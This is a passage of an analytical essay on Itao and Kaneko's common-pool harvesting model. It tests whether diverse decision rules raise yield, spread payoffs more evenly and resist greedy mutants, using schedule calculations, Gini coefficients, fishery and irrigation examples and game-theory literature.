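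The last step of the explanation is the weakest, because finer adjustment can lower the yield as well as raise it. If the players in a seven-step cycle harvested 18 times instead of 17, even perfectly steady harvesting at that rate would give a total fitness of only 0.48, compared with 0.69. Itao and Kaneko caution that long cycles make improvement possible but do not inherently improve efficiency. In their examples, the 50-step cycle has a lower yield than the 7-step one. Selection can favour rules that lead to a better frequency in an evolving population, but nothing guides the group towards a better frequency when an experimenter draws the rules at random, as Itao and Kaneko did to isolate the effect of diversity.

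### Why moderate diversity did best

To measure the average effect, Itao and Kaneko varied σ around many central rules with S between −25 and 0 and S/A between −1.3 and −1.1. As σ increased, the cycles became longer and, in groups of three or more, average total fitness rose and then fell.

Itao and Kaneko attribute the fall to players' harvesting frequencies becoming too different. The shape of the yield curve helps explain why such differences reduce the yield. By chance, some groups will have more greedy members and others more cautious ones. Overharvesting leaves less stock to regrow, so a group that is too greedy loses more than one that is too cautious by the same amount.

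Groups of two gained nothing from diversity. Itao and Kaneko point out that two players can only harvest together or take turns, and that two players who alternate already form equal clusters. A pair has no larger cluster to break up and no third player to move between clusters.

Even so, two players do not always harvest efficiently. By the model's equations, their total fitness is only 0.60 if they take turns without a break, but 0.96 if they both wait for a step after each has had a turn. Both players can use the same rule to do this, such as S = −10 and A = 8.5, so this large improvement does not require diversity.

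In the earlier two-player model, taking turns raises the yield considerably even when both players follow the same rule. The six-step turn-taking cycle, the best that Itao and Kaneko calculated, gives each player 85 per cent of the model's maximum fitness of 0.625. The best cycle in which both harvest together gives 69 per cent.

In that model, all six rules that Itao and Kaneko tested did worse against partners whose rules varied randomly around the tested rule than against partners using the same rule. The losses ranged from slight (0.01) to large (0.16). These figures cover only the player with the fixed rule, so the partner could have gained some of what that player lost. Still, they show no sign that diversity benefits a player in a pair.

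### Comparing harvesting schedules

The two-step cycle is a poor benchmark for diversity because it is one of the less efficient ways for five players to share the resource. The next table compares it with other schedules. The figures are calculated from the model's equations for a group of five, not taken from Itao and Kaneko's simulations. Each figure is the group's average catch per step, multiplied by 4, after the schedule has been repeated until the stock returns to the same levels in each cycle.

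| Schedule | Each player's harvesting frequency | Total fitness (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| All five harvest at every step | 1.00 | 0 |
| All five harvest every fourth step | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| All five harvest every fifth step | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Three harvest, then two | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Two harvest, then three, then nobody | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Two harvest, then another two, then one | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Two harvest at every step, in rotation | 0.40 | 0.98 |

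For example, if everyone harvests every fifth step, the stock is 0.096 after a harvest. Over the next five steps it grows to 0.183, 0.332, 0.554, 0.801 and 0.960. The group then harvests 90 per cent of the stock, or 0.864, which is 0.173 per step and gives a total fitness of 0.69.

The figure for three players alternating with two is slightly below the reported 0.543 because the table leaves out the start of the game. Averaged over 1,000 steps, the players' high starting wealth adds about 0.02 to the group's total fitness.

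Harvesting together every fifth step amounts to a closed season, and it gives a slightly higher yield than any of the three longer cycles that Itao and Kaneko illustrate. It does not require diversity, since five players who all have S = −9 and A = 1 will keep to this schedule once they are harvesting in step. But closing the resource for one step fewer reduces total fitness to 0.60, and closing it for one step more has almost the same effect.

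Closed seasons can raise catches in practice. Oliver, Oleson and colleagues (2015), in *Positive Catch & Economic Benefits of Periodic Octopus Fishery Closures*, studied 36 closures in southwest Madagascar, where villages stopped fishing on about a fifth of their octopus grounds for two to seven months. In the 30 days after reopening, landings from the closed sites were more than eight times as high as in the 30 days before closure, and the catch per fisher per day was 87 per cent higher. This jump could be catch that fishers had postponed, so Oliver and colleagues estimated what each site would have earned if it had stayed open. Twenty-seven of the 36 closures earned more than this estimate, and the average gain across all 36 was 305 dollars. Closures with a lot of reported illegal fishing tended to do poorly.

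The alternative to these closures was open access, not an ideal steady harvest. In the harvesting model, steady harvesting at the best rate always beats a closed season, but the model represents the stock as a single number and leaves out the age and size of individual animals. Its result need not hold for octopus. Octopus in Madagascar can grow from less than a gram to more than 3 kilograms within six to nine months, so there is good reason to let small ones grow. Oliver and colleagues note that, in some economic models, periodic harvesting beats steady harvesting when fishers cannot easily select what they catch.

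A closed season is also easier to enforce, which the table does not show. Itao and Kaneko observe that anyone who harvests during a closure is clearly breaking the rule, whereas offenders are harder to spot when different people harvest at different times. A community might reasonably accept a somewhat lower yield in return.

### How well identical players can do

In the schedules with the highest yields, players harvest a moderate amount at a time and let the stock recover. In one of these schedules, two players harvest, then another two, then one. Itao and Kaneko's example group had evolved this pattern by generation 3,000. The pattern has three clusters, so according to their results it needs players with different rules. This is the best evidence that diversity can contribute to a nearly optimal schedule.

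But the third cluster adds very little. Two clusters can reach 0.96 if everyone waits one step after both have harvested, compared with 0.98 for three clusters. In both schedules, each player harvests once every three steps. Adding a step of rest to the alternating pattern adds 0.43, while splitting the harvests among three clusters adds only another 0.02.

Identical players can settle into the schedule with a step of rest without anybody imposing it. In the run at S = −20 and A = 18, the five players ended in the alternating pattern. If they start again with the same wealths but with A = 15.5, then from the sixth step onwards the second and third players harvest in one step, the other three harvest in the next, and nobody harvests in the one after that. Their total fitness is 0.96, compared with 0.53 at A = 18.

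The rest from harvesting occurs because a lower A makes players less willing to harvest when the group is rich. After both clusters have harvested, average wealth is 0.224 and the stock is 0.36. At A = 15.5, a player harvests only if its wealth is below 0.191. The poorest players have 0.194, so they wait and the stock recovers. At A = 18, the cut-off would be 0.219, so they would harvest again immediately.

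At S = −20, the pattern with a rest can sustain itself when A is between 13.9 and 15.8, and the pattern without one when A is between 17.3 and 19.9. Itao and Kaneko drew their central rules from a range that runs from 15.4 to 18.2 at this value of S, so it includes some rules of each kind. A group that starts at A = 15.5 and reaches 0.96 can gain at most 0.04 from diversity, because the maximum is 1. Anything that makes members wait a little more often could help a group at A = 18 a great deal.

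The reported peak at moderate σ is an average over many such centres. It supports the claim that diversity helps when a group's shared rule has not been chosen carefully, since differences between players can break up a wasteful cycle, but it does not show that the best diverse groups outperform the best uniform ones. These calculations use one value of S and one set of starting wealths, and other starting wealths may sort identical players into different clusters. Even so, a single uniform group at 0.96 shows that a high yield does not require diversity.

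The uniform solution may be hard to maintain in an evolving population, where mutation keeps players from being exactly alike. The pattern with a rest still works with some variation, as long as each player harvests and waits at the right moments. But at σ = 0.1, a group centred on A = 15.5 would have values of A with a standard deviation of 1.55, and its values of S would vary too, so many groups would include someone who harvests during the rest.

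If yield rises when σ changes and the central rule stays fixed, there are therefore two possible explanations: differences between players may improve the pattern of harvests, or they may change how often the average player harvests. An experimenter could separate the two by comparing each diverse group with uniform groups whose shared S and A are adjusted so that they harvest at the same average frequency. If the diverse groups still had higher yields, the benefit would come from how they distribute their harvests over time. If the difference disappeared, a slightly more cautious shared rule would raise the yield just as much.

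## Equity: does diversity spread the payoffs more evenly?

Itao and Kaneko argue that diversity both raises the yield and distributes it more evenly. They say that players with different rules take turns in the better and worse positions, whereas identical players tend to stay in the positions they first reached by chance. The model's equations support this for one common harvesting pattern, but identical players can also share equally in the model.

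### Why identical players get unequal payoffs

Suppose five players with the same rule have split into a cluster of three and a cluster of two that alternate. Everyone harvests equally often, and each harvester takes 18 per cent of the regrown stock. The three leave 46 per cent of that stock behind and the two leave 64 per cent, so the larger cluster has more to harvest when its turn comes. The model's equations imply that each of its members takes about 0.056 per two-step cycle, 17 per cent more than the roughly 0.048 that each member of the smaller cluster takes.

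The 17 per cent figure comes from the growth rule, under which a stock of x grows by a factor of 2 − x in one step. The two leave 64 per cent of the stock they find, and this grows by a factor of 1.83 before the three harvest, so the three find 17 per cent more than the two did (0.64 × 1.83 ≈ 1.17). The three leave 46 per cent, which grows by a factor of 1.86, so the two always find about 15 per cent less than the three did (0.46 × 1.86 ≈ 0.85).

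Itao and Kaneko describe this as the majority exploiting the minority, although no player has a greedier rule. The rule "harvest when below average" does not correct the gap. With S = −20 and A = 18, a member of the smaller cluster has a wealth of 0.109 just after harvesting and would harvest again only below 0.100. The shortfall is too small to trigger an extra turn, and players cannot make up for it with a slightly bigger harvest because they can only harvest or wait.

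The gap depends on group size. If an odd-numbered group splits as evenly as it can, the same calculation gives the larger cluster's members an advantage of 31 per cent in a group of three and 7 per cent in a group of eleven. An even-numbered group could split into equal halves and have no gap.

A player's payoff depends on who harvested just before, and being in a larger cluster is an advantage only when it leads to a better place in the order. In the cycle that evolved by generation 3,000, two pairs and a single player took turns. The calculated payoffs per three-step cycle are 0.154 for each member of the pair that follows the single player, 0.143 for each member of the next pair, and 0.137 for the single player, who always harvests after two pairs in a row. The best-placed players thus get 13 per cent more than the worst-placed one.

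The order of harvesting can even favour the smaller cluster. When two players harvest, then three, then nobody, the two go first after the rest period and take 0.150 each, compared with 0.141 each for the three. If the three went first, they would take 0.159 each and the two only 0.116 each.

Equal starting conditions can also produce lasting inequality in other games. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) models two players who repeatedly choose between cooperating and defecting. Both learn in the same way, by adjusting how likely they are to cooperate in response to each of the other's possible moves. For some payoffs, small differences in their initial strategies grow until one player permanently earns more than the other, even though the exploited player has optimised its own strategy. In the harvesting model, the players'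 rules do not change, so the inequality comes only from where they end up in the cycle.

### Two measures of inequality

The simplest measure of equity is the ratio of the lowest payoff to the highest, which is 1 in a perfectly equal group. For the clusters of three and two, it is 0.048 / 0.056, or 0.85.

The Gini coefficient takes every member into account. It is the sum of the payoff differences between all pairs of players, divided by the product of the average payoff and the square of the number of players. In this group, six of the ten pairs contain one player from each cluster, and their payoffs differ by 0.0082. The players in each of the other four pairs have equal payoffs. The differences sum to 0.049 and the average payoff is 0.0528, so the Gini coefficient is 0.049 / (25 × 0.0528) = 0.037. Zero means perfect equality, and the maximum in a group of five is 0.8, when one player has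 everything.

In *An old-new measure of canal water inequity*, Anwar and Ul Haq (2013) applied the Gini coefficient and the related Theil index to irrigation in Pakistan, where farmers receive canal water in fixed turns. They defined equity as an equal depth of water, so a farmer with twice the land should receive twice the volume. A Gini coefficient is meaningful only once it is clear what should be equal. In the harvesting model, that is fitness per player, which over a long game is proportional to the average catch.

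### How roles rotate

When players use different rules, the clusters are less fixed and players can move between them. In Itao and Kaneko's seven-step cycle, the fifth player moves between two alternating pairs, and whichever pair it joins becomes the larger cluster for that step. In the 22-step cycle, three players form two alternating clusters and the other two move between them. In the 50-step cycle, only two players stay together and the other three come and go. Itao and Kaneko call this alternation of majority and minority roles "turn-taking of turns".

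One sequence that fits their description of the seven-step cycle has 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 players harvesting in successive steps. Its calculated total fitness is 0.64, close to the reported 0.656 once the players' starting wealth is included. Over the first seven steps, one pair harvests four times and the other three times:

| Player | Catch in steps 1–7 | Catch in steps 8–14 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
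| Each member of the first pair | 0.276 | 0.177 | 0.453 |
| Each member of the second pair | 0.177 | 0.276 | 0.453 |
| The fifth player | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.422 |

The stock's cycle lasts seven steps, an odd number, so the pairs swap places each time it repeats. After 14 steps, the large gap between them has disappeared. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.107 over seven steps to 0.011 over 14, which is less than a third of its value for the fixed clusters of three and two.

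The fifth player still ends up 7 per cent behind the others. It is always in the larger cluster and catches 9 per cent more per harvest than the others' average, but it harvests six times and they harvest seven. Rotation therefore removes the inequality between the pairs but leaves the fifth player at a small disadvantage for the whole game.

Irrigation engineers use a similar idea deliberately. *Irrigation Water Delivery for Equity Between Users* (Bishop and Long, 1983) sets out a procedure for scheduling turns that equalises the volume of water per unit of land and the share of day and night turns. A farmer's turn would always fall at the same hour if it came once a week, but would alternate between day and night if it came every seven and a half days, much as the odd length of the seven-step cycle makes the pairs change places.

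### Equal over what period?

No form of turn-taking can give equal payoffs at every moment. At any single step of the seven-step cycle, two or three players have a catch and the rest have nothing, so the Gini coefficient is 0.6 or 0.4.

Equality over a cycle is a more reasonable standard, provided the cycle is long enough for the players, as well as the stock, to return to their original positions. Over a lifetime, which is 1,000 steps in the model, a difference that reverses from one cycle to the next almost disappears, but one that repeats every cycle persists. For example, the clusters of three and two have a Gini coefficient of 0.037 over two steps and about the same over 1,000.

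If each step were a fishing season, the two pairs would take 14 years to even out, and a household that cannot save or borrow may not be able to wait that long. The model's fitness measure ignores this because it gives the same result for steady and irregular catches with the same total.

*Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes equal totals from regular turns. It studies a game in which simulated agents compete in each round for a prize that only one can have in full. The ideal is "perfect alternation", in which each of n agents wins exactly once in any n consecutive rounds. Two agents who win in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A also get equal totals, but they sometimes wait two rounds between wins and sometimes win twice in a row.

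Players can also have equal expected catches before chance sorts them into clusters. If five identical players split into clusters of three and two, and each has the same chance of any starting wealth, each has a 60 per cent chance of joining the larger cluster. Each player's expected catch is then 0.053 per cycle, even though the actual catches will be unequal.

Some fisheries assign fishing sites by lottery. In *Community-Level Natural Resource Management Institutions*, Kaivanto (2018) describes these lotteries as procedurally fair and shows that they can amount to a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by ignoring the draw as long as the others comply. But if fishers kept the same site for life, the losers would always have poor ones. In the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for a starting site and then moved to the next site each day.

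### Reasons to doubt that diversity is the cause

Identical players who all harvest every fifth step already receive equal payoffs, and their yield is no lower than on the longer cycles. The next table compares this schedule with others. All its figures are calculated from the model's equations, and the last column relies on Itao and Kaneko's finding that identical players form at most two clusters.

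| Schedule | Lowest / highest payoff | Gini coefficient | Possible with identical rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three harvest, then two | 0.85 | 0.037 | Yes |
| Two harvest, then another two, then one | 0.89 | 0.025 | No |
| Seven-step cycle, over 14 steps | 0.93 | 0.011 | No |
| Two harvest, then three, then nobody | 0.94 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Two harvest at every step, in rotation | 1 | 0 | No |
| All five harvest every fifth step | 1 | 0 | Yes |

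The case for diversity is strongest when the alternative is the pattern in the first row, because a group stuck in that pattern would become more equal if its clusters loosened. But identical players who rest for a step after both clusters have harvested already have more equal payoffs than the three clusters that evolved, and about as equal as those in the seven-step cycle. At best, diversity could produce the fully rotating schedule, which combines perfect equality with nearly the maximum yield, but nothing guarantees that a varied group will find it.

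Different rules can also give some members a lasting advantage. Suppose four players harvest in a third of the steps and the fifth in half of them. If the stock stays roughly steady, the fifth player gets 50 per cent more than each of the others, and the Gini coefficient is 0.073, twice that of the clusters of three and two. The group's average harvesting frequency is 37 per cent, which maximises the yield. High efficiency can therefore coexist with considerable inequality, as it can in public goods games where stronger members make sacrifices for the group.

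Early in the evolutionary run, group members commonly harvested at different frequencies, and Itao and Kaneko report that payoffs within the group varied more then than at generation 3,000. Payoffs became more equal as members harvested at more similar frequencies. Itao and Kaneko caution that long cycles do not inherently raise either yield or equality.

*Diversity and Adaptation in Large Population Games* gives some support from another kind of model, reporting that more players in minority games reach the highest wealth per step as diversity increases. For the harvesting model, however, Itao and Kaneko give individual fitness values only for example groups. They plot total fitness, cycle length, clustering and a mutant's gain for different values of σ, but no measure of inequality. Their claim about equity therefore has weaker support than their claim about yield.

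### A test of the claim

An experimenter could easily make the missing measurement by drawing many groups around the same central rules for each value of σ, running each group for 1,000 steps and computing the Gini coefficient of the five players' fitness. If moderate diversity promotes equality, the average coefficient should fall as σ rises from zero.

The ratio of lowest to highest payoff is useful alongside the Gini coefficient but a poor substitute for it. In the table above, the ratio ranks the seven-step cycle below the pattern with a rest, while the Gini coefficient ranks it above, because the ratio depends only on the two extremes. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The Coordination Gap* that researchers often leave members who got nothing out of such ratios, since including even one would reduce the ratio to zero. A group that shuts somebody out completely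 can then look fair.

They also found that a high score can arise without coordination. When five agents acted at random for 10,000 rounds, the one with the fewest outright wins had 93 per cent as many as the one with the most. Results from the harvesting model should be compared with a similar baseline. By a rough calculation, if five players each harvested at random in a third of the steps, a 1,000-step game would typically end with a ratio of about 0.9 and a Gini coefficient of about 0.02. That is about as equal as the evolved cycle of two pairs and a single player, so a low coefficient alone is not evidence of organised turn-taking.

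Total fitness should be reported with any measure of equality. Five players who harvest at every step destroy the resource, and their catches are then equal because they are all zero.

The experimenter should separate luck from built-in advantage by replaying each group many times with the same rules but new starting wealths. Averaging each player's fitness over the replays removes most of the luck, so the Gini coefficient of these averages measures the inequality that comes from the rules themselves. It would approach zero for identical players, however unequal each game was, but could be well above zero for varied players, even if rotation made the typical game more equal. Diversity might therefore reduce inequality within a single game while making it more predictable who will come last.

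## Resistance to invasion: does diversity keep selfish mutants out?

A group that keeps its stock high leaves plenty for a greedy newcomer to take, so a high, equally shared yield may not last. Itao and Kaneko report that moderate diversity also protects a group against such newcomers, because a mutant has to cope with several rules at once. Their simulations support this for a single rare mutant whose offspring compete with the whole population. The protection is probably weaker where competition is local, and the next successful invader may come from among the residents themselves.

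### Two definitions of stability

Maynard Smith's evolutionarily stable strategy has to meet two criteria, which Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, sets out. With h(m, r) again standing for a mutant's fitness against a resident, a resident rule r is evolutionarily stable if, for every other rule m:

- h(m, r) ≤ h(r, r)
- if the two are equal, h(r, m) > h(m, m)

The second criterion applies when mutants and residents do equally well against residents. It requires residents to do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

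Itao and Kaneko's looser definition of evolutionary robustness requires each mutant within a radius ε of the resident to meet only one of two conditions. The first, h(r, r) ≥ h(m, r), is Maynard Smith's first criterion without the tie-break. Neill notes that theorists call a strategy with this property collectively stable.

The second condition, h(r, m) ≥ h(m, r) > h(r, r) ≥ h(m, m), allows some mutants to gain by entering. For example, one resident rule in the two-player game has a fitness of 0.46 against itself. When it is paired with some less greedy mutants, both players have a fitness above 0.46, and the resident's is the higher of the two. Such mutants can spread but cannot replace the residents. If the four values in the condition were 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.40, the mutants would stop spreading once they made up a sixth of the population.

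Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, call a strategy robust if no mutant has a selective advantage against it in a finite population. This definition allows ties, so, as they point out, chance can still replace a robust strategy with a fragile one that behaves the same way, and a selfish mutant can then invade. Robustness within a tiny radius also means little, because Itao and Kaneko prove that every rule is robust within some distance unless it lies at the very edge of its region.

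### The mutant test

To test groups of five, Itao and Kaneko drew four residents around S = −20 and A = 17 and varied the S and A of the fifth player, the mutant, across the plane. They ran 100 trials for each pair of mutant values. The mutant's gain is its fitness minus the average fitness in a group of only residents.

When the residents were identical, small changes in the mutant's parameters could turn a loss into a gain. Successful invaders were rarest at intermediate σ. Itao and Kaneko report the same benefit in groups of three and of ten.

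The gain depends on the mutant's fitness and the residents-only average, and diversity can change both. If a moderate σ raises the total fitness of a residents-only group from 0.70 to 0.85, the average per player rises from 0.14 to 0.17, and a mutant with a fitness of 0.15 no longer counts as an invader, even if the residents do nothing to stop it. Since moderate diversity raised the average yield in the same model, part of the apparent resistance may be the higher yield counted a second time. Reporting the two quantities separately would show how large that part is.

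The same arithmetic may explain why a large σ protects less against invasion. Residents whose harvesting frequencies differ too much use the resource inefficiently, so a mutant can outcompete them with a lower payoff.

### Why varied triggers might help

In Itao and Kaneko's explanation, identical residents either all punish a greedy mutant by harvesting more or all hold back, so a mutant that stays just below the point at which they respond can exploit the whole group. Varied residents respond at different points, so a mutant that avoids triggering one resident's response may still trigger another's.

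These points follow from the decision rule. If the stock is 0.36, a resident with S = −20 and a wealth of 0.15 harvests once the group's average wealth exceeds 2.64/A. For A = 17, this threshold is 0.155. At σ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.141 for a resident one standard deviation higher (A = 18.7) and 0.173 for a resident one standard deviation lower (A = 15.3). If a mutant's greed raises the average to 0.16, the residents with A = 17 and A = 18.7 harvest, but the one with A = 15.3 does not.

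Identical residents are not quite as uniform as the argument assumes, because they can split into clusters with different wealths, and their triggers then differ at any given moment. σ adds variation within a cluster.

The next table uses the model's equations for steady harvesting to show how much protection each response gives. Residents normally harvest in a third of the steps, which gives each member of a residents-only group a fitness of 0.196. The mutant harvests in half of the steps, and a resident who responds does the same.

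| Residents who respond | Fitness of the mutant and of each responding resident | Fitness of each other resident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.246 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.142 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.119 | – |

The mutant gains unless at least three residents respond. Itao and Kaneko write that punishment by a single resident is enough, but in this calculation that holds only for mildly greedy mutants. If one resident responds, the fitness of a mutant that harvests in 36 per cent of the steps falls to 0.194, just below what it would have had by conforming. A lone resident would have to harvest in 74 per cent of the steps to cancel the gain of the greedier mutant in the table. The resident's own fitness would then be 0.29, making it a more successful exploiter than the mutant. A resident following the evolved rule would probably stop well before that, because it waits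 when it is rich.

Now suppose that each resident responds when the mutant's harvesting frequency exceeds a trigger level. This is a simplification, because residents in the model observe only the average wealth. In the uniform group, all four residents have a trigger of 45 per cent. In the varied group, the triggers are 36, 42, 48 and 54 per cent, which also average 45.

| Mutant's harvesting frequency | Responses, uniform group | Mutant's fitness | Responses, varied group | Mutant's fitness |
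|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0 | 0.209 | 0 | 0.209 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.229 | 1 | 0.210 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.252 | 2 | 0.201 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.119 | 3 | 0.171 |
| 55% | 4 | 0.111 | 4 | 0.111 |

Against the uniform group, the mutant does best by harvesting in exactly 45 per cent of the steps, for a gain of 0.056. Against the varied group, it does best at 42 per cent, for a gain of 0.022. Varying the triggers therefore reduces the mutant's largest possible gain by more than half.

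A uniform group can do better still by responding sooner. If all four triggers were at 36 per cent, the mutant could gain at most 0.013. As with the yield, diversity helps when the shared rule is poorly chosen, but a well-chosen shared rule can match it. However, residents who all respond to slight greed will also respond to slight mistakes, and in the two-player game a rule that often set off punishment did badly against partners with slightly different rules.

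### Ahead of the neighbours, behind the population

In one set of simulations, Itao and Kaneko gave the mutant S = −15 and A = 17, which makes it harvest more often than residents with S around −20. At intermediate σ, some residents responded and the mutant's fitness fell, but it stayed above that of the residents in its group. Itao and Kaneko still count the residents as robust because the mutant would have done better by following the residents' rule.

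The same pattern appears in the row with three responses in the first table, where the mutant's fitness is 0.171, compared with an average of 0.157 for the four residents in its group and 0.196 for members of undisturbed groups. The mutant would therefore spread if it competed only with the residents in its group, but not if it competed with members of undisturbed groups.

Reproduction depends on fitness relative to the population average. When only one of 100 groups contains a mutant, that average is almost 0.196 and the mutant's expected number of offspring is 0.88, so its line tends to die out. If the same group were the entire population, the average would be 0.160 and the mutant's expected number of offspring would be 1.07. The mutant would then spread while lowering everyone's fitness, including its own.

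For groups of five, the mutant does worse than the population average if the number of groups is greater than 1 + 0.8 × d/s, where d is the mutant's lead over the average resident in its group and s is its shortfall compared with members of undisturbed groups. In the example, d is 0.014 and s is 0.025, so two groups are enough. A mutant with a lead of 0.04 and a shortfall of only 0.005 would fall behind only if there were at least eight groups. Weak punishment can therefore deter invasion in a large population but not in a small one.

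Theorists have studied this effect of population size in other games. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended Maynard Smith's concept to finite populations. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) explain in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* that finding a stable strategy in Schaffer's sense for a symmetric two-player game amounts to solving a game in which each player's score is its own payoff minus its opponent's. When two players are the whole population, a player can therefore succeed by harming itself, as long as it harms the other more. Their applications include common-pool resource games.

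Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a close parallel. An extortioner adjusts its cooperation so that its surplus over the payoff for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its partner's. It therefore never does worse than its partner, but when two extortioners meet, neither gets any surplus. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) found that evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations. With their parameters, extortion lost its advantage in populations of more than about ten players.

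Stewart and Plotkin reach a similar conclusion for repeated public goods games. If the whole population plays in a single group, the only cooperative strategies that resist every mutant resemble tit-for-tat, and their cooperation breaks down when players make errors. If the population is much larger than each group, other robust cooperative strategies always exist, even in large groups. The difference arises because most of a player's competitors in a large population are outside its group and unharmed by what it does, which is also true in the harvesting game.

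The number of groups also matters in the harvesting model's full evolutionary runs. Itao and Kaneko found that, with group size fixed at M players, sustainable use required roughly e^(0.23M) groups, which is about 3 groups of five players or about 100 groups of twenty. These figures measure how hard it is for restraint to evolve from nothing, so they are only a loose guide to how many groups are needed for an established rule to keep mutants out.

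Lasting local competition could have the same effect as a small population. Itao and Kaneko reassign offspring to groups at random, so a mutant's children compete across the whole population. Suppose instead that each village always has five fishing households and young fishers copy the most successful household nearby. They would copy the mutant or a neighbour who had responded to it, and greedy harvesting would spread through the village. Other villages would stop this only if they sent out settlers or people copied across village boundaries.

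### Invaders the test leaves out

The sweep puts one mutant into a group at a time, which is reasonable while mutants are rare. If they make up 1 per cent of the population, a mutant has only a 4 per cent chance of sharing its group of five with another mutant. If they make up 10 per cent, the chance is 34 per cent.

Different kinds of mutant can also help one another. Neill gives an example in which residents earn 2 against each other and 4 against either of two mutant types. Each mutant type earns 2 against residents and 3 against its own kind, so neither can invade alone. But the two types earn 1,000 against each other, and together they take over. A milder effect could occur in the harvesting model. Suppose a group contains three residents, a greedy mutant who harvests in half of the steps, and a very cautious mutant who harvests in a tenth of them. If all three residents respond to the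 greedy mutant, the same steady-harvest calculation gives it a fitness of 0.227, above the 0.196 it would have had by conforming in an ordinary group. The cautious mutant would have few offspring, so this combination might not last.

An invader that knows the residents is harder to stop than a mutant picked from the sweep of S and A values. Against the four varied triggers, an informed invader would harvest in 42 per cent of the steps and accept a single response. In the model, groups are formed anew each generation, so no family of mutants can adapt to one mix of residents, but a newcomer to a village with lasting membership might learn whom to avoid provoking. The mutants in the sweep all use the residents' formula with different values of S and A, whereas a newcomer might follow another kind of rule, such as harvesting just before the largest cluster takes its turn.

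Finally, every player observes the average wealth exactly. If three residents with triggers of 0.141, 0.155 and 0.173 all overestimate a true average of 0.135 by 0.01, the first harvests without cause. Three identical residents with triggers of 0.155 would ignore that error, but an error of 0.025 would set off all of them, compared with two of the three varied residents. Varied groups might have more frequent but smaller false alarms. Whether these do more damage than rarer, larger ones depends on the size of the errors and on how quickly the stock recovers.

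### Residents as invaders

A diverse group may already contain a player whose rule can displace the others. The invasion test can miss this because it compares the mutant's payoff with the residents' average, which does not show how much the residents' payoffs differ.

The greedy player in the first row of the table of responses could also be a resident. If nobody responds, a greedy player has higher fitness than a restrained one, however many of its companions are greedy. With four restrained companions, a player's fitness is 0.273 if it is greedy and 0.196 if it is restrained. With four greedy companions, it is 0.119 if greedy and 0.114 if restrained. The greedy rule would therefore take over, and everyone's fitness would end up at 0.119. Diversity alone cannot prevent this, because the others have to respond to a greedy resident as they would to a mutant.

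Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that the evolutionarily stable strategy in contests between equals is likely to be mixed, which can mean a population made up of different types. Such a mixture lasts if each type does better when it is rare. Varied triggers do not obviously give rare types this advantage. Until someone sets them off, they do not affect fitness, so selection neither preserves nor removes the variation. When a mutant sets off some of them, the residents who respond do better than those who hold back (0.171 against 0.114 in the row with three responses). Frequent invasions could therefore favour the most easily triggered residents and make the group more uniform.

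The mutant sweep cannot settle this because Itao and Kaneko set the residents' diversity themselves and the residents do not reproduce. A direct test would start an evolving population at the σ that best resists mutants and let selection act on both residents and mutants. If the spread of S and A shrank within a few generations, the group would lose its protection even if no outsider had successfully invaded.

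## Diversity in public goods games

In a public goods game, diversity can help a group only by changing who contributes, how much they give or how long they keep contributing. Spreading use over time, which may help in the harvesting model, has no benefit here because using a public good does not deplete it.

In the standard game, each of N members may contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among all members. If N = 5 and r = 3, a contribution of 1 becomes 3, of which the contributor gets back 0.6. If all five members contribute 1, each gains 2, but any one of them would gain more by contributing nothing. The dilemma disappears when r is greater than N, because members then get back more from their own contribution than they put in.

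### Different thresholds for contributing

People often contribute only if enough others do. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Diversity and Collective Action*, modelled a group whose members contribute when the apparent share of contributors exceeds a critical level, and otherwise hold back. Each member expects its own choice to encourage others, though less so in a large group, and looks ahead over a limited horizon H. In a group of n members, the critical level is

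f = (nc − b) / (Hα(b − c))

where b is the benefit to the group from one contribution, c is its cost to the contributor and α is the rate at which members reconsider. With b = 2.5, c = 1, α = 1 and H = 9.5, the level is 0.25 in a group of six and 0.67 in a group of twelve. Two groups of six can each keep contributing indefinitely, but if they merge, their contributions will eventually collapse.

The collapse into defection can take a long time. Whether members intend to contribute or hold back, they do the opposite by mistake 7 per cent of the time. Contributions end when enough mistakes coincide to make the others give up. In Huberman and Glance's simulations, this took about 5,000 steps on average when all twelve members had the same threshold. When the thresholds were moderately diverse, with the same average and a standard deviation of 0.07, it took about 1,300 steps, roughly a quarter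 as long.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose all twelve members intend to contribute and each attempt has a 7 per cent chance of failing. The table gives the chance that a member sees too few contributors and wrongly stops contributing.

| Contributors the member needs to see | Chance of wrongly stopping |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.008% |
| 8 | 0.09% |
| 9 | 0.75% |

Raising a member's threshold from eight to nine adds far more false alarms than lowering it from eight to seven removes. If a third of the members have each of these thresholds, the average chance of a false alarm is 0.28 per cent, about three times the chance if everybody had a threshold of eight. Each member who stops contributing also leaves fewer contributors for the rest to see, so one member with a high threshold can set off a chain of others stopping.

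Huberman and Glance show that variation in thresholds acts approximately like extra noise. If observation errors have standard deviation σ₁ and thresholds have standard deviation σ₂, the combined noise is √(σ₁² + σ₂²). When the two are equal, the combined noise is 41 per cent higher than the noise from observation errors alone. The effect on the group's behaviour is much larger, because the expected time to a collapse depends exponentially on the noise.

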